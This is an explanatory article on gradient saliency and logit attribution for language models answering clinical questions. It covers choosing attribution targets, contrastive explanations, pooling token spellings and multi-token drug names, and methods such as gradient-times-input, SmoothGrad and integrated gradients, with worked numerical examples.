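# Finding Which Words Drive a Language Model's Medical Answers: Gradient Saliency and Logit Attribution

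## From clinical question to answer token: the background

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Clinicians and researchers ask these models medical questions, such as which disease fits a set of symptoms, which drug suits a patient, or whether a dose is safe. The answer doesn't show which words in the question influenced it. Input attribution methods try to identify these words by giving each word a score. Gradient saliency, one of these methods, calculates the scores from how the model's score for the answer responds to tiny changes in the input. Logit attribution, a companion technique, divides the answer's score among the model's internal parts.

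*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) uses a prompt that begins "A patient has fever, productive cough, and chest crackles on exam." and ends with "The most likely diagnosis is", with "Pneumonia" as the expected answer. (Crackles are short popping sounds heard over the lungs through a stethoscope, often where fluid has collected.) Marinescu and colleagues computed gradients with respect to the model's weights to find out which layers handle knowledge about diseases. Scoring the words of the prompt uses the same mathematics, but the gradients are computed with respect to the input.

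### From words to vectors

The model first splits the prompt into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. A common word like "patient" is usually one token, but "crackles" may be one token in one model and two or three fragments in another, because each model family has its own vocabulary. A score for "crackles" may therefore have to be calculated from its fragments' scores.

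For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the length of the list at some hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds something to it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

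$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}_i^{l} + \text{FFN}_i^{l}$$

The middle term comes from attention, the only step at which positions exchange information. The last term comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Each layer adds both terms to the old vector, so the residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

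Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head at position $i$ computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for its own position and every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The weights settle where the information comes from, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ settles what the head copies and in what form.

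The pneumonia prompt ends with the token "is". Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one. Such a model could learn only which words tend to follow "is", so fever, cough and crackles would have no effect on its answer. In a full model, attention carries information from the symptom words to the "is" position, often through other positions. One head may move information from "chest" to "crackles", and a head some layers later may carry the combined information onward.

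Attention weights alone are not a reliable explanation of a model's answer. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a large weight on a short vector has very little effect, and *Jacobian Scopes*, a 2026 paper on token-level attribution, warns that attention scores do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output.

### From the last position to a probability

The last prompt position is the decision token, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. The model rescales the final vector there and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

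$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose "Pneumonia" has a logit of 6, "Bronchitis" 4 and "Tuberculosis" 3, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The exponentials are about 403, 55 and 20, which gives probabilities of roughly 84, 11 and 4 percent. Adding ten to all three logits would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the differences between logits. This is one reason to explain the lead of "Pneumonia" over "Bronchitis" (a contrastive target) rather than the logit of "Pneumonia" alone.

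If "Pneumonia" spans several tokens, the model predicts only the first of them at the decision token. Direct logit attribution works because the final vector is a sum, so its product with the unembedding matrix is also a sum, with one term for each head and each feed-forward layer.

### What a gradient measures

A gradient is a list of slopes. Suppose one of the numbers in the vector for "crackles" is 0.50 and the logit of "Pneumonia" is 6.00. When we raise the number to 0.51 and run the model again, the logit rises to 6.03. The slope is therefore about 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. The exact slope is the value this ratio approaches as the step shrinks toward zero.

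Every number in every token's vector has its own slope, so a prompt of 20 tokens with 4,000 numbers each has 80,000 slopes. Backpropagation, the algorithm developers also use to train the model, computes them all in a single backward pass, which avoids nudging each number separately. Saliency methods then combine each token's slopes into one score.

### What an auditor may want to know

An auditor looking at the answer "Pneumonia" might ask whether it rests on the crackles, the patient's sex, or the format of the question. Attribution methods can score only tokens that are in the prompt, so they can score "crackles" but not the patient's sex, which this prompt doesn't mention. To test whether sex matters, the auditor would have to write one version of the prompt about a man and another about a woman, and compare the answers. Bau Lab's course notes on attribution, *Week 7*, list inappropriate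 reliance on demographic features among the things the method can help detect, but it can do so only when the prompt mentions those features.

A prompt's format can affect the logits. The words "The most likely diagnosis is" make a disease name likely as the next token, whatever the symptoms. They can raise the logits of "Pneumonia" and "Bronchitis" by similar amounts, which changes each score a lot but hardly affects which disease scores higher. Chat products also wrap the user's text in markers that the user never sees. The model processes these markers even when a heat map shows only the patient's description.

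Even for "crackles", the question of whether the answer "rests on" the word has at least three meanings, and people often run them together.

One is sensitivity to a small change, which the gradient measures. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that an image saliency map shows how much the predicted score would change, relative to the size of the step, if one pixel changed by an infinitesimal amount. Changing a pixel slightly still gives a possible picture, but the idea is stranger for text because there is no word a tiny step away from "crackles".

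Another meaning is the effect of removing the word. The auditor deletes the token, runs the model again and records the difference $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$, where $f$ is the score of the answer. The slope of 3 does not determine this difference. If the logit changed linearly, reducing that one number from 0.50 to zero would lower the logit by 1.5, but the model is nonlinear, so the actual drop could be 0.2 or 4.

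The two measures can disagree even when the function is linear. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an example with two features whose slopes are 1.05 and 10. The second feature matters far more by slope. But if the first has the value 100 and the second the value 1, say, they contribute 105 and 10 to the total, which reverses the ranking.

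Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, found the same gap in a real, though small, network that judged the sentiment of film reviews. On the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the saliency fell almost entirely on the second clause. Yet the network rated the sentence very negative, and when the researchers fed it the second clause alone, it confidently rated that clause positive. The first clause must therefore have decided the sentence's rating despite its low saliency. Li and colleagues attributed this to the gradient being only a rough approximation in a highly nonlinear model.

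*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains a limitation of deletion, which measures what a feature adds to the full input and ignores every other combination of features. For example, fever and productive cough may be enough to keep "Pneumonia" as the top answer without the crackles, and fever and crackles may be enough without the cough. Deleting the cough or the crackles alone would then change little, although deleting both might change the diagnosis.

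The third meaning is a clinical reason. A physician cites crackles because they point to a process in the lungs, whereas a model may respond to the word only because it often appears near "pneumonia" in text. *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018) recounts a well-known example in which a history of asthma raised a model's predicted chance of survival for pneumonia patients. The institution admitted all pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care however ill they were, so asthma was associated with milder illness in its records. A gradient or a deletion test could correctly detect asthma's influence on that model, but this would not make asthma a clinical reason to expect survival. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes the same problem in images, where heat maps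 highlight surgical staples and pen marks that were correlated with the disease label in the training data but have no bearing on the disease.

### Faithful or merely plausible

A clinician who sees "crackles" highlighted in red will probably agree with the explanation, because a clinician would have cited crackles too. Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, while faithfulness is how well it matches what actually determines the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should evaluate the two separately, and that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against human-provided correct answers, because a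 wrong diagnosis needs explaining as much as a right one.

A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Conversely, in the pneumonia case, a map that puts most of its weight on "exam" or "is" looks broken but might be more faithful than one that looks sensible.

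Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to establish how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A method might be good enough for one-word diagnoses but poor for questions about doses.

### From image maps to generative models

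Gradient saliency in its present form began with images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, approximated the class score as a linear function of the pixels near one photograph, and ranked the pixels by the size of their slopes. They noted that a similar technique had already been used in Bayesian classification. The maps were often noisy, and later variants averaged the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the image or, in integrated gradients, along a path from a neutral input to the real one. In 2015 Li and colleagues applied saliency to language, using word vectors in place of pixels. Gehrmann and colleagues later trained networks to detect ten conditions, including advanced heart disease and alcohol abuse, in 1,610 hospital discharge summaries, and adapted Li's measure to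 find the most influential phrases. Clinicians rated the relevance of these phrases at 2.44 on average on a scale from 0 to 3, against 1.9 for concepts from a conventional extraction system. These ratings measured the plausibility of the phrases. Each of these networks had one output for one condition, whereas a generative model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so researchers must first decide which tokens stand for the answer. For multiple-choice questions, *ABLE* (2026) scores every question token against the log-probability of each answer option. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four models classify patients' diabetes risk as HIGH or LOW. They pooled the variant spellings of each word, compared the two probabilities at the last prompt position, and used the gradient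 of the log-odds between them to score the prompt tokens.

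## Choosing which answer the scores explain

Saliency scores explain a single number, called the attribution target, which an auditor has to choose before scoring the words of a prompt. *Large language models for mental health* (2024) reports that Llama-3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Each token has its own logit, with its own slopes and so its own map of the prompt. Two auditors who choose different targets can get different maps from the same model and prompt without either making a mistake.

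For the pneumonia prompt, the target could be the logit, probability, or log probability of "Pneumonia", or the difference between its logit and that of another answer such as "Bronchitis".

### Logit, probability and log-probability

The plain logit is the easiest to compute, but part of it may not affect the answer, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, consider an input that raises every logit at the same rate. The plain logit's slope can be arbitrarily large while the probability's slope is zero. Training doesn't correct this, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities. Two training runs could produce models that behave identically around a given input but have very different plain-logit maps.

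Lerma and Lucas (2023) deliberately built such a case in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They computed a quantity from an image classifier's activity in the upper left corner of the picture and added it to the logit of every class. This did not change the probabilities or the heat maps based on them, but heat maps based on the logits now highlighted the upper left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

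The probability has a different weakness. Its slope with respect to an input number $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_i p_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. If only two answers are in play, this equals $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the lead of one logit over the other. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model is undecided, about 0.13 at 84 percent and 0.001 at 99.9 percent. Every word in a prompt shares the factor, so the ranking of the words survives. But a confident answer gets a nearly blank map, and comparing the scores of two patients may reveal more about the model's confidence than about the words.

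Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the $p_c$ in front of the bracket. With two answers, a factor of $1-p$ remains, so the scores no longer shrink toward zero for unlikely answers, but they still do for near-certain ones.

### Why the difference between two logits is simpler

Write $Z$ for the sum of exponentials by which softmax divides. Then the log-odds of two tokens $a$ and $b$ are

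$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \log\frac{e^{z_a}/Z}{e^{z_b}/Z} = z_a - z_b$$

$Z$ depends on the whole vocabulary, but it cancels because it is the same for both tokens. In the earlier example, with logits of 6 and 4, "Pneumonia" leads "Bronchitis" by 2, so the model gives it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability. Anything that raises both logits equally also cancels, including the quantity Lerma and Lucas added to their classifier. No factor shrinks the scores as the model becomes more confident.

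Very small leads are still risky to explain. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used logit differences in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study why models choose wrong tokens, and kept only cases with a lead above 1, which means odds above about 2.7 to 1. They note that storing a model's numbers at lower precision can by itself shift logits by around 0.5.

### Contrastive explanation

A logit difference also suits the question a clinician would probably ask, which is why the model said pneumonia and not bronchitis. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this kind of question to language models. They call the predicted token the target and the rival the foil, and replace the gradient of the target's score with the gradient of a difference:

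$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th input token, $q$ is the model's output score, $y_t$ is the target and $y_f$ is the foil. Any method that turns a gradient into a word score can use $g^*$ in place of the ordinary gradient.

They argue that a next-token prediction settles many things at once, such as part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and that an ordinary map mixes the evidence for all of them. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary map tends to give the highest score to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking".

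Invented numbers illustrate the same effect in the pneumonia prompt. Suppose "diagnosis" raises the logits of both diseases by 3, and "crackles" raises them by 1.2 and 0.1 respectively.

| Word | Effect on "Pneumonia" | Effect on "Bronchitis" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| diagnosis | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| crackles | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

When the target is the logit of "Pneumonia" alone, "diagnosis" gets the highest score. When the target is the logit of "Pneumonia" minus the logit of "Bronchitis", "diagnosis" gets 0 and "crackles" gets 1.1, enough to triple the odds of pneumonia over bronchitis. Both maps are correct, but the score for "diagnosis" explains only why a disease name comes next, which few auditors want to know.

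The log-probability falls in between, because it amounts to a contrast with every other token at once. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, set out the formula while repeating earlier experiments by Wang and Wang on image classifiers. Apart from a constant factor, the score of an input for answer $c$ is

$$\phi^c - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s\, \phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_c}$$

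where $\phi^s$ is the input's score for the plain logit of $s$, and $\alpha_s$ is the rival's share of the probability that the answer leaves over. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves an equivalent result for Grad-CAM, a common way of making heat maps from gradients.

Suppose "Pneumonia" has a probability of 60 percent, "Bronchitis" has 20, and ordinary words such as "a" and "likely" have the other 20. Each group of rivals then has a weight of one half. Neither "diagnosis" nor "crackles" affects the logits of the ordinary words, so "diagnosis" scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and "crackles" scores 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15. "Diagnosis" still ranks first, but now because it raises disease names relative to ordinary words. If the prompt requires a disease name, so that ordinary words have only 2 percent and "Bronchitis" has 38, the scores become 0.15 and about 1.1. The log-probability scores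 are therefore close to those from the two-way contrast when one rival has nearly all the remaining probability.

In the image experiments, Eriksson and colleagues adjusted pixels in the direction each map indicated. Adjustments based on the weighted contrast, or on the contrast with the single strongest rival, raised the probability of the class and the network's accuracy, while those based on the plain-logit map raised the logit instead.

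Yin and Neubig tested contrastive maps on grammar and in a user study. For the grammar test, they used sentence pairs in which a known word determines the correct form, as "teenagers" calls for "themselves" rather than "herself", and checked how high each map ranked that word. Contrastive maps of GPT-2 and a similar model generally ranked it higher than ordinary maps did, and the advantage tended to grow with the distance between the word and the prediction. This is encouraging for clinical prompts, where the symptoms may be far from the answer. In the user study, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 percent of the time without a map, 64.0 percent with an ordinary gradient-times-input map and 65.6 percent with a contrastive one. The improvement was statistically significant but small, and the students were not typical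 readers.

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found much less benefit. They trained classifiers on four text datasets and compared both kinds of map with the words people highlighted. For positive or negative sentiment, the two kinds were practically identical. For biographies of people in five medical occupations, both matched the human highlights about equally well, even though people marked an average of four words when asked a contrastive question and eight otherwise.

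These results don't necessarily conflict. Eberle and colleagues' classifiers had between two and eight possible outputs, so they never had to make disease names more likely than other words. A generative model computes logits for its whole vocabulary even when the prompt permits only two answers, so contrasting those answers removes more from the scores, including the effect of words that make both disease names more likely.

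### Choosing the rival

A contrastive map depends on the rival answer as much as on the answer being explained. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) illustrates this with a dentist's biography. Almost any mention of patients would explain why the person is a dentist rather than an accountant, but explaining why they are a dentist rather than a surgeon requires different evidence.

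For the pneumonia prompt, an auditor could use "Fibrosis" as the foil instead of "Bronchitis". Fibrosis is a scarring of the lungs that also causes crackles but usually no fever. Suppose "crackles" raises the logit of "Fibrosis" by 1.3, and "fever" raises "Pneumonia" by 0.9 and "Bronchitis" by 0.7 but lowers "Fibrosis" by 0.3. Against bronchitis, "crackles" scores 1.1 and "fever" 0.2. Against fibrosis, "crackles" scores −0.1 and "fever" 1.2. The most important word changes from "crackles" to "fever", even though the model and the prompt are the same. Similarly, in Yin and Neubig's example, "dog" stands out when the foil for "barking" is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking".

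Tan and colleagues measured how much the choice of rival answer changed the scores. For each of 12 failures, they built three alternative pairs of tokens, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring input tokens stayed the same. This suggests the map is fairly stable, although 12 cases are few and all the alternatives were plausible. A far-fetched rival could change the map more. For example, Marinescu and colleagues used the logit difference between "Angina" and "Pneumonia" when they swapped activity between prompts to locate medical knowledge. Angina, a heart condition, is a convenient rival for that purpose, but using it in a word map might give a high score to anything that mentions the lungs.

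Finding a good rival can also be hard. Tan and colleagues accepted a rival token only if substituting it for the wrong one led the model to a correct answer. They searched the model's ten most likely tokens, then those of a larger model, and finally chose by hand. They still found no valid rival for 67 percent of the failures on an instruction-following test, and excluded them. Finding a rival is easier in diagnosis, because a clinician can usually name the main alternatives. It is safest to choose the rival before looking at any map and to report it with the scores. Otherwise an auditor who wants "crackles" to rank highest can keep trying rivals until it does.

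### When several tokens mean the same answer

So far each answer has been a single token, but "HIGH", "High" and "high" are three different tokens, and each may have another version that begins with a space. *Say Anything but This* (2026) found many pairs of tokens that differ only in the leading space in tests of Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. Comparing only one spelling of each answer can therefore give the wrong result. Suppose a model assigns "HIGH" a probability of 30 percent, "High" 25, "LOW" 42 and "Low" 3. Comparing only the all-capitals forms puts LOW ahead, although HIGH has 55 percent in total.

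To pool the spellings in their diabetes-risk prompts, Liu and colleagues defined a family of six tokens for each answer: three capitalisations, each with and without a leading space. Their attribution target is

$$S(x) = \log\left(\frac{P_{\text{HIGH}}(x)}{P_{\text{LOW}}(x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $P_{\text{HIGH}}$ is the sum of the probabilities of the six HIGH tokens, and $P_{\text{LOW}}$ is the same sum for the LOW tokens. A positive $S$ means that the model prefers HIGH. In the example above, $S$ is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2, whereas the two capitalised tokens alone would give −0.34. $Z$ cancels here too. The gradient of $S$ is a weighted average of the slopes of the HIGH logits minus the same average for LOW, in which likelier spellings count for more. The probabilities have to be added before taking the logarithm, because adding logarithms would multiply them.

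The two families held at least 98 percent of the total probability in every run, partly because the model was instructed to respond with exactly one word. This share is worth checking for any target, because if a chat model is about to begin its reply with "The" or "Based", the logits of HIGH and LOW correspond to answers it is unlikely to give at that position.

Synonyms cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different strings for one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", divide its probability between them. Drugs have generic and brand names. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend, 1,718 responses named the stimulant lisdexamfetamine or its brand Vyvanse. Of these, 408 used only the generic name, 343 only the brand name and 967 both. The brand name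 appeared in 67 percent of such responses to clinicians and 85 percent of those to people asking for themselves. If the target is only "lisdexamfetamine", words that identify the writer as a patient might get negative scores merely for shifting probability to the same drug's brand name.

No list of synonyms is complete, but *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that missing synonyms cannot change which answer wins if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. Liu and colleagues left out at most 2 percent of the probability, so the omissions could not change the winner when the gap was above two percentage points.

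### Names of several tokens

Most drug names don't fit into one token. *MedEIR* (2025) shows a general-purpose tokenizer cutting "amoxicillin" into "am", "ox", "ici" and "llin", and "prednisone" into "pre", "d", "nis" and "one". The model predicts these pieces one after another, so the probability of the name is a product and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(\text{amoxicillin} \mid x) = \log p(\text{am} \mid x) + \log p(\text{ox} \mid x, \text{am}) + \dots$$

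The auditor feeds the name to the model token by token, adds up the log-probabilities and uses the total as the target. Adding logits instead would not work, because two rival names share the same $Z$ only at their first token. Their later tokens follow different text, so $Z$ no longer cancels. To pool a generic name with a brand name, the auditor computes the probability of each whole name and adds the two.

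Explaining only the first token takes less computation. If the four tokens of "amoxicillin" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, their logarithms are −1.20, −0.11, −0.01 and −0.01, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token and leaving out the rest loses little. This fails when the first token is ambiguous. For example, "pre" could begin "prednisolone", "pregabalin" or "prescribe", and a map for "pre" would mix the evidence for all of them. To contrast two names with the same beginning, the auditor should append the shared tokens to the prompt and take the logit difference at the first token where the names differ.

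The last piece of a drug's name would be a poor substitute for the full name, since the endings of drug names often mark a class. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented names such as "dimicillin" and found that models often treated them as real drugs in the class the ending suggests. A map for the ending of "amoxicillin" might at best explain why the model chose a penicillin, but more likely it would explain how the model completes a word it has already begun.

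### Answer letters or answer words

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problems of synonyms and split names. If option A is pneumonia and option B is bronchitis, the target can be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". However, the letters have meaning only through the list of options in the prompt, so the map will also score the option texts and their labels. A model may also favor one letter regardless of which diagnosis it stands for. Swapping the options and computing the map again, with the sign of the target reversed, helps to separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the letter.

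A restricted choice may also differ from what the model would write freely. Mo and colleagues measured whether a model took a drug to be real in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and by reading its full answers to the same questions. They found 334 real drugs whose names OLMo-3-7B, an open model, barely distinguished from nonsense words. Judged by the probabilities, the model accepted 23 percent of these drugs as real, but in its written answers it treated 48 percent as real. A map of "Yes" against "No" would explain the choices behind the lower figure, even if users only read the written answers.

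## Scoring input words with gradients

Once an auditor has chosen a target, such as the logit of "Pneumonia" minus the logit of "Bronchitis", making a word map takes six steps:

1. The tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, and the model looks up a vector $x_t$ for the token at each position $t$.
2. In the forward pass, the model runs on these vectors and produces the logits at the decision token.
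3. The auditor's program combines the logits into the target, a single number $F$.
4. In the backward pass, backpropagation computes the slope of $F$ with respect to every number in every token's vector. Each token now has a gradient vector $g_t = \partial F / \partial x_t$, which is as long as $x_t$.
5. A formula reduces each gradient vector to one score.
6. The program merges the scores of word fragments into word scores and turns these into colors.

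The first four steps are exact apart from rounding. If "cough" appears twice in the prompt, each occurrence gets its own gradient vector. A program that reads the gradient from the model's table of token vectors gets the sum of the two instead. The last two steps lose information, and the simplest methods differ only in step 5.

### Reducing a gradient vector to one number

Real token vectors are too long to print, so suppose each has only two numbers. Suppose also that two words have the same gradient vector.

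| Word | Vector | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crackles | (0.5, 0.2) | (3, −4) | 5 | 0.7 |
| exam | (0.2, 0.5) | (3, −4) | 5 | −1.4 |

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector:

$$\|g_t\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_d g_{t,d}^2}$$

where $d$ runs over the numbers in the vector. *Jacobian Scopes* proves that this is the largest effect a small step of fixed length could have, whatever its direction. A norm of 5 means that moving the vector by 0.01 can change the target by at most about 0.05.

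A norm is never negative, so a word that favors pneumonia can look the same as one that favors bronchitis. The sum of the absolute values, 7 for both words, has the same problem. The average of the raw slopes can be negative, as it is here (−0.5), but its sign doesn't show which diagnosis the word favors. In many current models, a developer could flip the sign of the first number in every token's vector, and of the weights connected to it. This would change the average to −3.5 without changing any of the model's answers.

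In images, each slope has a meaning because it belongs to the brightness of a pixel. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) still got clearer maps of photographs in *SmoothGrad* by using absolute values. They suggest this is because the same object can produce slopes of either sign, such as a ball that produces negative slopes when it is dark on a bright background and positive slopes when it is white on a dark one. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset.

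Gradient times input recovers a usable sign for text:

$$x_t \cdot g_t = \sum_d x_{t,d}\, g_{t,d}$$

This product is how much the target would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero and the slopes stayed constant. The score of 0.7 for "crackles" therefore counts toward pneumonia, and the −1.4 for "exam" toward bronchitis. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares the product to how practitioners inspect a linear model, multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature.

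Positive and negative terms can still cancel in the sum. The 0.7 for "crackles" comes from +1.5 and −0.8, and a token with +10 and −10 would score zero although the model is very sensitive to it. Another side effect, noted by Smilkov and colleagues, is that an input of zero always scores zero. If black is coded as 0, a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

The layers of a language model first rescale each vector to a standard size, so doubling a vector before this step hardly changes the result. The product of vector and gradient is therefore close to zero across the step. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites a calculation that a linear approximation of this rescaling leaves 99 percent of the value in a constant term that belongs to no input. The scores don't vanish, because the token vectors also travel onward in the residual stream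 without rescaling, but they may not add up to anything near the target.

### Merging fragments into words

If "crackles" is split into three tokens with gradient-times-input scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, the natural score for the word is their sum, 0.7. Adding signed scores leaves the total for the prompt unchanged. It also hides the fact that one token had a negative score, but this usually matters little because a fragment such as "ack" has no clinical meaning.

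Norms are harder to merge. Suppose the three fragments of "crackles" have gradient norms of 5, 1 and 1, and the single token "cough" has a norm of 4. "Crackles" ranks above "cough" if we take the sum (7) or the maximum (5), but below it if we take the average (2.3). Sums tend to give long drug names higher scores, and averages lower the score of a name whose first fragment carries nearly all the influence. Another option is to join the fragments' gradients into one long vector and take its norm, which is $\sqrt{25+1+1}$, or about 5.2. This still measures the largest effect of a small step, now taken in all three fragments' embeddings together.

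The same choices arise for larger units. A dose of "0.5 mg" may be split into four tokens, and a pharmacist has no use for a separate score for the decimal point.

Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea (2026), in *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, used integrated gradients to score the words of death certificates. Their model picks the underlying cause of death from a line such as "Male, 40 years: (Sepsis, unspecified) due to (Necrotizing fasciitis)". They normalized the token scores before combining them into word scores, and this order can matter. Stretching the scores to run from 0 to 1 also shifts them, so a word with four fragments receives the shift four times. Dividing every score by the same number leaves the words' relative scores unchanged.

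Normalizing also hides how large the original scores were. If a program divides each prompt's scores by the highest one, "crackles" can be the darkest red for two patients even though it scored 2.0 for one and 0.1 for the other. A single extreme score can make all the others look blank. Smilkov and colleagues found that saliency maps of images could be almost entirely black unless they capped the highest values, at around the 99th percentile. A short clinical prompt has too few tokens for such a cap, and printing the scores next to the words is simpler.

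### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps often look noisy, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes themselves fluctuate over tiny distances. They took one photograph and changed it by an amount too small to see. The network classified every version along the way correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel changed sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many slightly altered inputs:

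$$\hat g_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_t(x + \epsilon_k)$$

Here $g_t(x+\epsilon_k)$ is the gradient for token $t$ after adding random noise $\epsilon_k$ to the input vectors. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For images, a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 samples made little further difference.

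The result equals the gradient of the target averaged over the noisy inputs, so SmoothGrad describes a blurred version of the model. With text, the blurring covers points that correspond to no token, and the auditor has no natural scale, such as pixel brightness, for choosing $\sigma$. The program should also average the gradient vectors before taking a norm. The gradients (3, −4) and (−3, 4) average to zero, but their norms average to 5, so averaging norms would preserve the fluctuation that SmoothGrad is meant to remove.

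Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might be central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing would make the explanation less faithful even though the map looked better.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Averaging over a small neighborhood doesn't help when the function is flat throughout it. Sundararajan and colleagues give a minimal example:

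$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The function $f(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is below 1, and equals 1 otherwise. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both 0. But $f$ is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, and since $x$ is the only input, it must be responsible for the difference.

For example, $x$ could be the evidence for a lung infection and $f$ a signal inside the model that cannot rise above 1. If a patient had more evidence than the signal needs to reach 1, all of that evidence would get a score of zero. Using a logit difference as the target keeps the final softmax from flattening the scores, but the same flattening can still happen inside the network.

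Integrated gradients deals with saturation by starting from a baseline input $x'$, moving in a straight line to the real input, and averaging the gradients along the way. For each token, the score is

$$\text{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_t}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered, and all tokens move together. In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in $f$.

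This agreement is no accident. As $\alpha$ grows, $F$ changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all the input numbers, of each number's distance times its slope. Adding up these changes along the whole path gives

$$\sum_t \text{IG}_t = F(x) - F(x')$$

a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness is what gives the size and sign of a score a meaning. If the target is the lead of "Pneumonia" over "Bronchitis", a score of 1.1 for "crackles" is 1.1 units of log-odds.

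The signs can be informative. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the inside of a lesion scored negative and its edge scored positive. They concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary, which a map of absolute values would have hidden.

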